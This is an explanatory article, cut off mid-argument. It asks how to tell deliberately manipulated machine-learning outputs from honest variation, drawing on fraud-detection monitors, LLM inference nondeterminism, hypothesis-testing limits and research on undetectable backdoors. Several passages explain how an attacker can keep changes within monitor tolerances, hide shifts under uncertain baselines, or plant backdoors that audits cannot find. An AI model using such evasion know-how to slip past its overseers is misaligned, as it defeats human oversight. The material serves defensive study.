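# Detecting adversarial manipulation in noisy machine-learning outputs

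## How fraud models and their monitors work

Machine-learning systems learn patterns from past data and apply them to new cases, and some of their outputs are wrong even when nobody interferes. A fraud model, for example, lets some stolen-card payments through and stops some honest customers. Manipulation is a deliberate change to a system's inputs, training data, model or outputs, made to get a result the system would not otherwise give. Differences in outputs that arise without manipulation are called honest variation. Because of this variation, the people who run these systems have to accept some deviation, called the tolerance, before they raise an alarm. An attacker can therefore look for a useful result that stays within the tolerance. If the defender can neither narrow the tolerance nor collect enough data to expose small deviations, the manipulation goes undetected.

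Payment-card fraud is a convenient case for studying the problem because the attackers are real and researchers have described the defences in some detail. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes a five-layer system modelled on an industrial partner's. The Fraud Detection Handbook, an online textbook, uses the same layers in *Credit card fraud detection system*.

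### One payment, from terminal to investigator

Suppose someone uses a card to buy headphones from an online shop. The payment request contains little more than the merchant, the cardholder, the amount, and the date and time. The terminal queries a server at the card issuer, which checks within milliseconds whether the card is active, whether the balance covers the purchase and how many earlier attempts were made. The request then goes through blocking rules, which are if-then statements that investigators write by hand. Real rules are confidential, but Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give a made-up example that denies any internet payment to an unsecured website. Blocking rules use only the information in the request, and they have to be precise because every false alarm blocks a legitimate purchase.

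If no rule fires, the issuer authorises the payment. In this design the classifier runs only after authorisation, so a high score comes too late to stop the payment for the headphones, though it can still lead to a block on the card and prevent the next fraud. Other systems order the layers differently. *ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing fraud rules, describes one where the model scores the payment first and the rules then use the score and features to accept the payment, decline it or raise an alert.

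The raw features are the facts of the payment and fixed facts about the card and terminal, such as the card brand. The system also computes aggregated features from the history of the card and the terminal. These help because a purchase of 180 euros is hard to judge by itself but stands out on a card whose usual purchase is 20 euros. The example model in the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Precision top-k metrics* has fifteen inputs, of which only three describe the payment itself: its amount, whether it fell on a weekend and whether it happened at night. The other twelve summarise the customer's recent spending and the terminal's recent traffic and risk over windows of one, seven and thirty days.

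Hand-written scoring rules and a classifier both use this combined list. A rule might assign a score of 0.95 if the previous payment was made on another continent less than an hour earlier. Such rules cover only the tricks investigators have already discovered. The classifier, often an ensemble of decision trees, learns from labelled past payments and estimates a probability of fraud from all the features at once. In the Mastercard paper *Proactive Detection of Model Degradation in Financial Fraud Prediction with Delayed Labels* (Sethi, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the model *f* flags a payment with features *x* when *f*(*x*) > θ, where θ is the threshold.

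Investigators can check only a few alerts a day. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues therefore treat the day's alerts as the *k* payments with the highest scores, where *k* is the number staff can handle. With *k* fixed, the score needed to trigger an alert depends as much on staffing as on risk. Live systems, however, raise alerts as payments arrive. An investigator calls the cardholder, marks the payment as genuine or fraudulent, blocks the card if necessary and returns the label to the system for retraining. Some banks also examine a random sample of payments to find fraud that the model misses. *FAA Framework* (2025), a proposal to automate investigations with a language model, calls this practice crucial for finding new patterns.

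Every other payment stays unlabelled until the cardholder disputes it or enough time passes that the system counts it as genuine by default. The label delay is the time between a model's decision and finding out whether it was right. According to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Baseline fraud detection system*, most feedback arrives within about a week, while Sethi and colleagues put the delay at one to six months.

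### Watching the model

Separate tools monitor the model itself. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), their basic task is to find out how well the model performs now and whether it has got worse. Error rates measure this directly, but only once labels arrive. Until then, monitors rely on the distributions of the inputs and scores.

*Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro, 2019) describes a score monitor built at the fraud-detection company Feedzai and run on more than 22 million real payments. The monitor compares a histogram of the latest scores, covering about half a day, with a histogram of roughly the three days before, and reduces the difference to a single number. An alarm goes off when that number exceeds the 95th percentile of its own past values, so what counts as normal depends on how much the scores have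 varied before. For one of their two clients, the team lowered the cut-off to the 85th percentile because they expected more anomalies, and they later suspected that this had added false alarms.

Sethi and colleagues train another model to predict the fraud model's errors before any labels arrive. They set the alert thresholds by hand, so the system alerts when the estimated share of fraud value caught falls below 75% of its baseline or estimated false positives rise above 125% of theirs. These margins are wide enough that a manipulation could cut the share of fraud value caught by a fifth without triggering an alert, as long as the number of false positives stayed the same.

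More monitoring tools have since become available. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (2026), a review, lists distances between distributions, fixed thresholds, trained anomaly classifiers and language models used as judges. It treats interpreting a finding (its cause, its severity and whether it is valid) as a separate task. That task is hard partly because of drift, which is change over time in the data a model receives or in the relation between the data and the right answer. Drift can occur without an attacker, as when customers change their habits. Some changes do not appear in the inputs. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) altered what counted as fraud in a set of about 590,000 payments while keeping the inputs the same, and the label-free monitors missed the change.

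### Where manipulation can enter

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks by what the attacker controls or can access: test data, training data and its labels, the model, its source code, or the ability to send queries. For a fraud system, the main targets are the input, the training data and the model, plus one the taxonomy's list leaves out, the output on its way to the user.

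Fraudsters usually attack a model by manipulating its inputs. In an evasion attack, they choose inputs that a trained model misclassifies, for example by scoring fraud as genuine. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen and colleagues, 2025) divides a payment's features by what the fraudster can control or know. The fraudster controls the amount, may know fixed facts about the card, and normally cannot see the aggregated features, which depend on past transactions by the card and terminal. A fraudulent payment does not have to look innocent to a human observer, as attacks on image classifiers usually do, because people review only the few most suspicious payments. However, the fraudster can test the system only by making real payments, and can lose the use of the card if one fails.

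Poisoning is manipulation of the training data. In a backdoor attack, one form of poisoning, the attacker plants a pattern that triggers a chosen error when it appears but leaves the model's behaviour unchanged on most cases. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, consider poisoning a minor threat here, since the training set is generally not online and even many fraudsters in parallel could hardly inject enough payments to matter. The 2017 study's data support this view, with more than 75 million payments over three years, or nearly 70,000 a day. Still, the rule that undisputed payments count as genuine gives fraudsters a small opportunity to poison the training set without access to the bank's data, because a fraud that neither the system nor the cardholder notices is added with the wrong label.

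The model can also arrive already compromised, from a supplier or through altered code. Vassilev and colleagues point out that an organisation may be unable to audit a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, as it often can with open-source software. They also warn of malicious actors who subtly manipulate the outputs of systems that people rely on. In a payment system, that could mean changing a score between the classifier and the threshold. A monitor that reads the scores as they leave the classifier would miss the change, because it happens later.

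### Counting detections and false alarms

The Fraud Detection Handbook gives an example using one day of simulated payments. A very small decision tree scores the payments, and investigators check the 100 with the highest scores.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 26 | 29 | 55 |
| Genuine payments | 74 | about 9,400 | about 9,500 |

The total for genuine payments is an estimate from the average daily volume in the data; the other counts follow from the handbook's figures. The detection rate, which statisticians call power and machine-learning researchers call recall, is the share of target cases that the test flags, here 26 of 55 fraudulent payments, or 47%. The false-alarm rate is the share of honest cases that the same test flags, here 74 of about 9,500 genuine payments, or 0.8%. Even at this low rate, roughly three of every four payments checked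 on this day are genuine. Sethi and colleagues instead define "false alarm rate" as false positives divided by true positives, which would give 2.8 on these counts.

A detection rate can be measured on single payments, batches of payments or whole systems, and a rate for one does not carry over to the others. Nor does a rate for ordinary fraud carry over to fraud designed to get past the model. The attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that get the result the attacker wants whether or not anyone notices, has to be measured separately, because models with similar detection rates for ordinary fraud can differ widely on it. Lunghi and colleagues trained two classifiers on simulated payments. The random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) caught 82% of ordinary frauds and the neural network caught 81%. They then tested both against an attack program that learned from which of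 its payments went through but could not see the card's or terminal's history. Over its first 4,000 payments, the program succeeded 28% of the time against the forest and 97% of the time against the neural network.

Detection and false-alarm rates both depend on the threshold. AUC, the area under the curve that plots one rate against the other, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a detector scores a random manipulated case (or, for a fraud model, a random fraud) above a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Summary* describes AUC as poorly suited to problems where one class is rare. For example, if there are 9,500 genuine payments in a day, an AUC of 0.99 means that on average 95 of them score higher than a given fraud, enough to nearly fill a list of the 100 highest-scoring payments.

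### Catching fraud and noticing manipulation

All of these counts can describe whether a system caught the fraud. Noticing that somebody was manipulating the model is a separate task, but the two are easy to confuse because both are called detection.

Pinto and colleagues illustrate their monitor with an attack that the classifier misses. A bot sends a burst of fraudulent payments, the classifier gives them low risk scores, and they go through. But the burst adds an unusually large number of low scores to the recent histogram, which increases its distance from the reference period and triggers an alarm that alerts operators to the change.

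When the monitor raises an alarm, the operators know that the scores have shifted but not why. An attack, a sale on a popular item or a data field that suddenly goes missing can each shift them, and the right responses conflict. The operators might relax the model for a sale and tighten it for an attack, while a missing field calls for a software repair. Pinto and colleagues asked data scientists to rate 100 reports, 52 from alarms the monitor had raised and 48 from periods it had not flagged. The raters were more confident that the alarms were genuine in the first group, but over the whole set they did not see significantly clearer patterns there, and for one of the two clients even the difference in confidence was not significant at first. The raters worked with the data daily, and they were asked only whether each alarm was genuine, which is easier than judging whether an adversary caused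 it.

A fraud model can also go wrong while its overall figures stay steady. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) simulates a fraud model that, after retraining, begins to decline payments partly on the basis of a feature that stands in for a protected characteristic. The overall decline rate stays at 12.5%, and the fraud loss per transaction moves from 0.023 to 0.024, well within the noise between batches, so the model looks fine by any count of fraud caught. A monitor of total losses from wrong decisions does not trigger in 200 batches. One that tracks how closely the model's decisions follow their proper basis triggers after 13, but it needs labels, so in practice it would run weeks late. The simulation models a bad retrain rather than an attack, but someone who deliberately changed the model and kept the totals steady would produce the same figures.

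Investigators can stop a fraud without recognising the manipulation behind it. If they block ten suspicious payments one by one, each looks like ordinary theft, even if one person sent all ten to learn what the classifier accepts. Vassilev and colleagues describe detecting an attack on a model as an ongoing challenge.

Any of the 29 frauds that the decision tree missed could have scored low because the tree was too crude, because fraud had changed since training, or because the fraudster chose an amount that would keep the score under the threshold. The score would look the same in each case, so the evidence to distinguish them has to come from other outputs or from knowledge of how the system behaves when no one is manipulating it. When is that evidence enough to tell a manipulated output from an ordinary mistake?

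## Why machine-learning outputs vary

To recognise a manipulated output, a defender first needs to know how outputs behave without manipulation. Randomness can make the same model give different outputs each time it runs on the same input. Outputs can also be wrong because of uncertainty, when the model lacks the information or skill to settle a case. Repeated runs do not remove this uncertainty or the errors it causes.

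A language model that picks its words partly by chance has much more randomness than a fraud classifier built from decision trees, which has almost none. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) recomputed mortgage, income, employment and hospital decisions on several processors. Their tree-based models never changed a decision as long as the stored model stayed the same.

Such a classifier's errors are just as repeatable. The small decision tree in the Fraud Detection Handbook's example would miss the same 29 of 55 frauds on every run. If a fraudster then shaped one more payment to score below the threshold, the tree would miss 30 of 56, and the share of missed frauds would rise from 53% to 54%. Rerunning the tree would not distinguish the manipulated error from the others, because all of them would repeat.

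### Errors and real changes in the data

Some variation comes from measurement error in the model's inputs, which is the gap between a recorded value and the true one. The amount of a card payment is exact, but a feature such as the terminal's recent risk counts only frauds that have already been reported. A terminal where thieves used ten stolen cards yesterday may therefore appear low-risk today. The size of the error depends on the feature and on how quickly cardholders report fraud, so no general figure exists.

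Chance also affects the labels a model learns from. *Observational Multiplicity* (2025) treats these labels as one random draw among many that could have occurred, and examines the effect on individuals. Suppose that an average of 3 in every 100 payments of some type are fraudulent. One month's sample of 100 might contain one fraud and the next month's six. Models trained on the two samples could perform about equally well overall and still give the same customer different probabilities.

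Drift, such as the rise in spending before Christmas, adds variation whose size depends on the business and the season. It is harder to remove than random noise, because an operator can average out the noise by running the model many times, but every run would contain the same seasonal change.

### Training the same model twice

Training usually starts from random numbers, which the software generates from a value called the seed. Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025), in *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, measured how much these numbers affect diagnoses from medical images. For each of twenty combinations of dataset and model type, they trained 50 copies that differed only in the random starting values of the last layer. Statistical tests detected no difference in accuracy among the copies, except for two of the thousand. Yet the share of images whose diagnosis depended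 on the choice of copy ranged from 1.2% in one blood-cell combination to 50% in one breast-ultrasound combination.

As a rule of thumb, two models from a well-calibrated group disagree about as often as one of them is wrong. A group is well calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often it is right. A model with a 5% error rate should then disagree with a retrained copy on roughly 5% of cases. A bank that sees individual decisions change after retraining therefore has little reason for alarm, but tampering at that moment would be harder to notice because the bank already expects some decisions to change.

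Lockfisch and colleagues also found images that every copy got wrong. Comparing copies reveals only the cases that depend on the seed, so it cannot detect these.

Tree-based models seem steadier, at least on average. In *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025), a random forest scored 0.96 on a sentiment-analysis task with a standard deviation of about 0.001 over 100 seeds, while deep-learning models varied severely. Individual decisions can still change when the average is steady. A bank that retrains a model also usually changes the data as well as the seed. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) describes an experiment with sets of 253 decision trees that predict whether a person has a job. Varying the training data in any of several ways produced a more diverse set of good models than varying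 only the seed and the tree settings.

### Eighty answers to one question

Language models add variation each time they generate text. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks something other than the most likely token. At temperature zero, it always picks the most likely token (greedy decoding), so the same prompt should give the same text every time.

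A language model often gives different outputs for the same prompt, even with greedy decoding, which picks the most probable token at each step. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) describes a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open model, was given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding. The runs produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, as far as Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

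The differences come from rounding. Computers store most numbers in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits. Double precision, the standard 64-bit format, keeps 53 binary digits. Above 2^53, or about 9 × 10^15, it has no room for odd numbers, so 10^16 + 1 rounds back to 10^16. The order of the additions then decides the answer:

(10^16 + 1) − 10^16 = 0

(10^16 − 10^16) + 1 = 1

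Language models typically run in coarser 16-bit formats and add up thousands of products in every layer. The processor splits each sum into parts in a way that depends on the batch, the group of requests it handles together. Batches grow when the server is busy, so other customers' traffic can change the order of additions behind one customer's answer, even though repeating a calculation with an identical batch would give the same result. When Horace He used software that keeps the order fixed at any batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

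### When rounding changes a decision

A rounding error δ can flip a classifier's decision only if it is at least as large as the distance between the score *s* and the threshold θ, that is, if |*s* − θ| ≤ |δ|. In greedy decoding, the equivalent of the threshold is a tie between the two most likely tokens.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, measured both distances for three small language models on three types of GPU, the processors that run most such models. With 16-bit arithmetic, moving from one GPU type to another typically shifted the gap between the top two tokens by Δ = 0.063 on a logarithmic scale, which changes their relative odds by about 6%. Few tokens are that close to a tie. The share of tokens with a gap smaller than some small value *x* was about ρ*x*, with ρ between 0.06 and 0.17 depending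 on the model. Only a shift in one of the two directions brings the tokens closer together, so the chance that a given token flips is about

*p* ≈ ½ρΔ

With ρ = 0.1, that gives 0.3%. In a text of *L* tokens, the chance of at least one flip is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*, or 79% for 500 tokens. After the first flip, the model continues from different words, and the texts usually diverge. The same rounding noise can therefore leave a one-word answer unchanged 997 times in 1,000 but change most long answers.

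Measurements fit this pattern. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared two 16-bit formats on the same hardware. Zhang and Chu used a four-billion-parameter language model to make single yes-or-no decisions.

| What changed | What the researchers compared | Share that differed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPU type | Whole answers | 31–100% | Cooper and colleagues |
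| Batch composition, same GPU | Whole answers | 0–25% | Cooper and colleagues |
| 16-bit format | Whole answers | 49–100% | Du and colleagues |
| Rounding inside multiplications | Single decisions | At most 0.035% | Zhang and Chu |
| Switch to an 8-bit format | Single decisions | 0.1–4.1% | Zhang and Chu |

The figures for whole answers overstate the practical effect, because two texts can differ in wording but agree in substance. When one of Du's models wrote computer programs, only 26% were identical in both formats, but 98% gave the same result when run against the tests. On a set of school maths problems, however, the same model's final answer changed from right to wrong, or the reverse, in 19% of cases.

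The 4.1% figure for 8-bit formats also needs care, because it comes from a hospital task on which the model was barely better than guessing and its scores clustered near the threshold. Still, 8-bit formats are a common way to cut the cost of running a model, and they can shift decisions mostly in one direction. Zhang and Chu found that switching a larger model to 8-bit on the employment task raised the share of people selected from 45% to 54%.

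Rounding noise has the most effect where the model is unsure. With two candidate tokens, a small shift Δ in the gap between them changes the first one's probability *p* by about *p*(1 − *p*)Δ. A shift of 0.063 moves a probability of 50% by 1.6 percentage points, but one of 99% by only 0.06. Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) saw the same pattern in *Beyond Reproducibility* when they ran prompts 50 times alongside other requests that varied. About 90% of the token probabilities they tracked moved by less than 0.01 of a percentage point, and roughly 1% moved by as much as five points.

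Changing several components together can produce larger differences. In *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models*, Wimbauer, Möller and colleagues (2026) asked one model whether England lost a game in the 1966 World Cup. The model's probability of "yes" was 38%, 50% or 56%, depending on the software and GPU used to run it.

### Providers and their settings

A customer who uses a model over the internet usually cannot see the number format, the software version or every setting. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI published its Kimi K2 models for others to host, users complained that quality differed between providers. The company then built a public test, the *K2 Vendor Verifier*. It sends 4,000 requests to a provider and checks whether the model calls a tool, such as a search function, in the same cases as on Moonshot's own service. Both missed and extra calls lower the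 score, called F1.

Even repeated runs of Moonshot's own service did not match perfectly. In the November 2025 results, their scores averaged 76% for K2 Thinking and 84% for K2 0905, and Moonshot attributes the mismatch to the model's inherent randomness. The company therefore set the pass marks at 73% and 80%, slightly below the lowest scores from its own service. Most providers passed, but two fell short on each version, with scores between 50.6% and 72.2%. The lowest scorer made 644 tool calls where Moonshot's service made 1,274, a difference that is hard to attribute to chance. The provider at 72.2% missed the pass mark by less than a point, and its score alone isn't enough to tell whether it had a fault or an unlucky run.

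Many of the causes turned out to be innocent. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* traces a significant portion of the odd benchmark results to wrong decoding settings, including temperature. *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, from the makers of the widely used serving program vLLM, recommends versions of Kimi K2 with updated chat templates, the files that turn a conversation into the model's input. But a provider that secretly substituted a cheaper version of the model could also score in the low seventies, or stay just above the pass mark and attract no attention.

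Even a correct template can mislead a tester. Cooper and colleagues found that the template for one of their models inserted the current date into every prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts gave different answers on different GPUs. With a fixed date, there would have been no differences. A tester who did not know about the date would probably have blamed the hardware.

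### Three bugs that passed for noise

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a more serious case from 2025. On 5 August a bug began sending about 0.8% of requests for the company's Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer inputs, where the answers were worse. Two more bugs followed on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, and the other could make the software drop the most likely token. On 29 August a routine change in how the company distributed traffic made the first bug affect more requests, and two days later it peaked at 16% of Sonnet 4 requests.

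Users began complaining about Claude in early August, but Anthropic found the first reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The company later said it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes, which kept the test scores up. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and the symptoms differed between platforms.

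The delay is easier to understand given how little the misrouting could have lowered the overall success rate. Even if every misrouted request in early August had failed completely, the drop would have been only 0.8 percentage points. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that when only the serving set-up changed, the accuracy of several smaller models varied with a standard deviation of up to 1.6 points on a set of 500 maths problems and up to 8.4 points on a much shorter maths contest. Tests like these could easily miss a 0.8-point drop.

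Nobody was trying to hide these bugs, and an accident made the first one twenty times more common, which made it easier to detect. Someone degrading a service on purpose could have kept the rate at 0.8%, but they would need a goal that so few bad answers could achieve.

### Noise as an obstacle to the attacker

Randomness can also hinder an attacker. Wimbauer and colleagues built an attack that identifies the software and hardware behind a language model from its answers alone, which could help an intruder choose a known security flaw to exploit. The attack recognises rounding differences between systems. At temperature zero it identified every component correctly. At temperature 0.9, even with 50 answers to each prompt, its average accuracy fell to 76% for the main serving program, 58% for the GPU and 46% for the routine that computes attention, a central step in these models. These figures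 were still above the 25%, 33% and 17% expected from guessing.

How well noise protects a system depends on how often the attacker needs to succeed. Suppose a manipulated input works on 80% of independent random draws. If it has to work ten times in a row, the attacker succeeds only 11% of the time. If one success in ten attempts is enough, the attacker is almost certain to succeed. A deterministic classifier always gives the same input the same score, so repeating an attempt doesn't change the result. A fraudster who finds a payment that passes can repeat it until the card's history or a retrained model changes the score. If the payment fails, the fraudster has to change something before trying again.

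## What makes a manipulation detectable

An auditor who suspects manipulation has to decide whether a batch of outputs came from an honest system or a manipulated one. Statisticians call this a hypothesis test. The auditor sets a rule in advance for which batches will raise an alarm. How well any such rule can work depends on how much the probabilities of the possible outputs differ between the two systems.

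In a hypothetical case, a lender's model approves 2.0% of applications from a high-risk group. Somebody alters the model to approve 2.2%, which adds one approval per 500 applications. The lender knows the original rate exactly and watches only the number of approvals.

### From one decision to thirty thousand

After a single decision, the lender can do no better than raise an alarm if the model approved the application. That rule has a false-alarm rate of 2.0% and a detection rate of 2.2%. No other rule can separate the two rates by more than 0.2 percentage points, which is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Equivalently, Vallinayagam, Pensia and Jog (2026) state in *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* that the false-alarm rate plus the share of manipulated cases missed is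 at least 1 minus the total variation distance. Here that minimum is 0.998, compared with 1 for random guessing.

Evidence builds up over many decisions. An approval is 1.1 times as likely from the altered model as from the honest one, and a refusal is 0.998 times as likely. The lender can add up the logarithms of these ratios, +0.095 for each approval and −0.002 for each refusal. When the altered model is running, the total rises by an average of about 0.0001 nats per decision, which is the Kullback-Leibler divergence *D*. By the Chernoff–Stein lemma, if the lender holds the detection rate fixed, the lowest possible false-alarm rate shrinks roughly as e^(−*nD*) over *n* decisions. *Decentralized Stealth Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025) applies the lemma from the attacker's side, where a smaller divergence means a smaller chance of detection.

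For small shifts, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% detection rate needs about 3.1 nats in total, which works out at about 31,000 decisions. The standard formula for sample size, from NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a guidance page of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the same answer:

*n* ≥ [(1.645 √(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842 √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) / (*p*₁ − *p*₀)]²

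Here *p*₀ is the honest rate and *p*₁ the manipulated one. The constant 1.645 sets the false-alarm rate at 5%, and 0.842 sets the detection rate at 80%. In 31,000 decisions, the honest model would approve about 620 applications, with a standard deviation of about 25, and the manipulated model would approve about 682. An alarm set at 661 approvals would go off for about 5% of honest batches and 80% of manipulated ones.

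If the attacker halves the shift to 0.1 points, the lender needs about 123,000 decisions to detect it equally well, roughly four times as many as before. This is because the gap between the two expected counts grows in proportion to the number of decisions, while the random scatter grows only with the square root of that number.

This rule fails when the honest system never produces the output. Suppose a model never approves applicants under 18, and somebody alters it to approve 0.2% of them. About 800 such applications would give an 80% chance of at least one approval, and a single approval would prove that the model had been altered. Halving the approval rate to 0.1% would only double the number of applications needed. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, use a similar pair of distributions to show that the usual estimate of sample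 size can be too high.

### When the honest rate is not one number

A lender rarely knows the honest rate exactly, because it changes with the mix of applicants, the season and each retraining. Suppose it can be anywhere from 1.8% to 2.2%. An altered model that approves 2.2% could then have the same rate as an honest one. Measuring the rate over a billion decisions would give a very precise estimate but would not show whether the model had been altered. Statisticians call an "honest" hypothesis that covers many legitimate configurations a composite null.

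What counts is the gap between the manipulated rate and the nearest honest one:

| Honest rate | Manipulated rate | Decisions needed |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 2.0% | 2.2% | About 31,000 |
| Exactly 2.0% | 2.1% | About 123,000 |
| Anywhere from 1.9% to 2.1% | 2.2% | About 129,000 |
| Anywhere from 1.85% to 2.15% | 2.2% | About 524,000 |
| Anywhere from 1.8% to 2.2% | 2.2% | No number is enough |

The theory behind this goes back to the statistician Peter Huber, who in 1965 replaced each of the two distributions with a set of distributions close to it. If the two sets overlap, no test can separate them in the worst case. Vallinayagam and colleagues found that a test whose sets allow for slightly too little contamination can fail completely as data accumulate, while one whose sets allow for slightly too much can need a far larger sample. The lender would allow for too little if it assumed that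 the honest rate never exceeds 2.1% when it sometimes reaches 2.15%. With enough data, its test would then raise an alarm in practically every honest month at 2.15%.

Radio engineers call the same limit a wall. In *SNR Walls for Signal Detection*, Tandra and Sahai (2008) studied receivers that look for a weak signal without knowing the exact strength of the background noise. Below a certain signal-to-noise ratio, such a receiver cannot detect the signal reliably, however long it collects data. *BCI-Walls* (2022), which applies the idea to brain recordings, puts the wall at ρ − 1/ρ, where ρ measures the uncertainty about the noise. If the noise could be about 5% stronger or weaker than its nominal level (ρ = 1.05), the wall is about 0.1, so a signal with less than about a tenth of the noise's power cannot be reliably detected.

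Research on covert communication shows how much an attacker gains from this uncertainty. When the noise strength is known, the amount of information a sender can hide in it grows only with the square root of the number of transmissions. *Total Variation Distance Based Performance Analysis of Covert Communication over AWGN Channels* (Luo, 2020) calls this limit the square root law. Likewise, if the lender's honest rate is known to be 2.0%, an attacker who wants to keep the lender's two error rates adding up to at least 0.9 can hide about 35 extra approvals in a million decisions, and only about 70 in four million. If the honest rate might be as high as 2.2%, the attacker can add 2,000 in every million for as long as the uncertainty lasts.

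*On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (Lau, 2016) criticised earlier work for considering only the worst case for the watcher. A lender may know how the honest rate usually varies, which makes manipulation easier to detect. Suppose each month's honest rate is equally likely to fall anywhere from 1.8% to 2.2%, independently of other months, and the attacker always adds 0.2 percentage points. With a 5% false-alarm rate, the lender can detect the manipulation at most 55% of the time from one month's data, however many decisions that month contains, and about 90% of the time from three months' data. More months help because the honest variation averages out, but a lasting change in the applicants would not.

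A tolerance can also be part of the test. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, compare a model's current answers with those of an approved version on a score such as toxicity. Their null hypothesis is that the two versions' scores differ by no more than a chosen amount, ε. They set ε to zero and tested copies of Llama 3 whose safety training they had removed. With up to 2,000 samples per test, the detection rate reached almost 80% even for the copies closest to the original, and the false-alarm rate stayed below 5%. If an auditor sets ε above zero to allow for routine updates, an attacker can also shift the scores by up to ε without the test counting it as a change.

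### Four meanings of "undetectable"

Researchers use the word "undetectable" for situations that call for different defences.

A manipulation is undetectable, no matter how much data or computing power is available, when the outputs have the same probabilities as those of some honest system. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (2017) calls an attack strictly stealthy only if the Kullback-Leibler divergence is zero at every step. The lender's 2.2% meets an equivalent condition when honest rates can reach 2.2%.

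*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows how to make the manipulation of an entire model nearly undetectable. A malicious trainer chooses the random numbers in a network's first layer so that a secret change to any input barely affects the output. The trainer can then create pairs of very different inputs that produce almost the same output. Even someone with all the weights and unlimited computing power could hardly tell the altered network from an honest one. Honest networks also contain such pairs, so finding them by exhaustive search would not reveal the manipulation. The proof covers networks whose first layer is random, stays fixed during training and strongly compresses the input. It also restricts the later layers and requires whole-number inputs.

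Other manipulations could be detected in principle, but not with a feasible amount of computation. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company plants a backdoor and sells customers advice on changing a few digits of the requested amount so that the bank always approves the loan. One version of the backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The altered classifier behaves normally unless the digits of an application contain a valid signature. Without the key, the bank has no practical way to find even one application that the altered and original classifiers would treat differently.

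That version is hidden from a bank that can only submit applications and see the answers. For two simpler types of model, Goldwasser and colleagues hide a backdoor even from a bank that has the weights and the training data. The proofs assume that no efficient algorithm can solve certain mathematical problems. They also cover only the classifier as delivered, not what happens when the backdoor is used. If the company sold enough approvals, the approval rate would rise and the loans would start to default, and the bank could test for either change without understanding the backdoor.

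Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proved that an attacker who works only through the labels of training examples cannot get this protection. If training on those labels can teach the model the secret rule, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by the same procedure. In tests on four language models, a simple secret rule became easier to recover as the backdoor became more effective, and the models never learned a rule that was too hard to recover. The defender still needs examples of the trigger, which may be hard to find if the attacker seldom uses it.

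*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, 2024) describes ways to remove or weaken backdoors without detecting them. One method removes all backdoors, but it works only if the correct answers follow a particular mathematical pattern.

A third group of manipulations cannot be detected reliably with the data at hand. If the lender knows that the honest rate is 2.0% but has only 5,000 decisions, its test has about a 27% chance of detecting a manipulation that raises the rate to 2.2%. A lender with six times as many decisions would probably detect the same manipulation. Waiting for more decisions also helps, provided that the honest rate stays constant and the attacker does not stop.

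Finally, a test can detect a change without showing that it was deliberate. Suppose the lender's alarm goes off at 690 approvals, and a faulty retraining would have raised the rate to 2.2%, just as an attack would. The count is then equally likely under either cause. If the lender thought beforehand that one such shift in twenty was an attack, the probability of an attack is still one in twenty. Richter and colleagues do not try to separate the causes, and mention both updates and intentional modifications as reasons a certified model might change. Proof of intent would have to come from other evidence, such as access logs, altered code or a link between the extra borrowers.

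### The argument that manipulation can hide in noise

The case for thinking that attackers can hide in honest variation has four premises:

1. Machine-learning outputs vary even when nobody interferes.
2. A monitor has to tolerate this variation, or it will raise too many false alarms.
3. An attacker can achieve something worthwhile without leaving the tolerated range.
4. The defender can neither narrow the range nor collect enough data to expose a small shift.

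If all four are true of a system, manipulation can pass unnoticed.

That outputs vary is hardly in dispute, though a language model's vary far more than a stored decision tree's.

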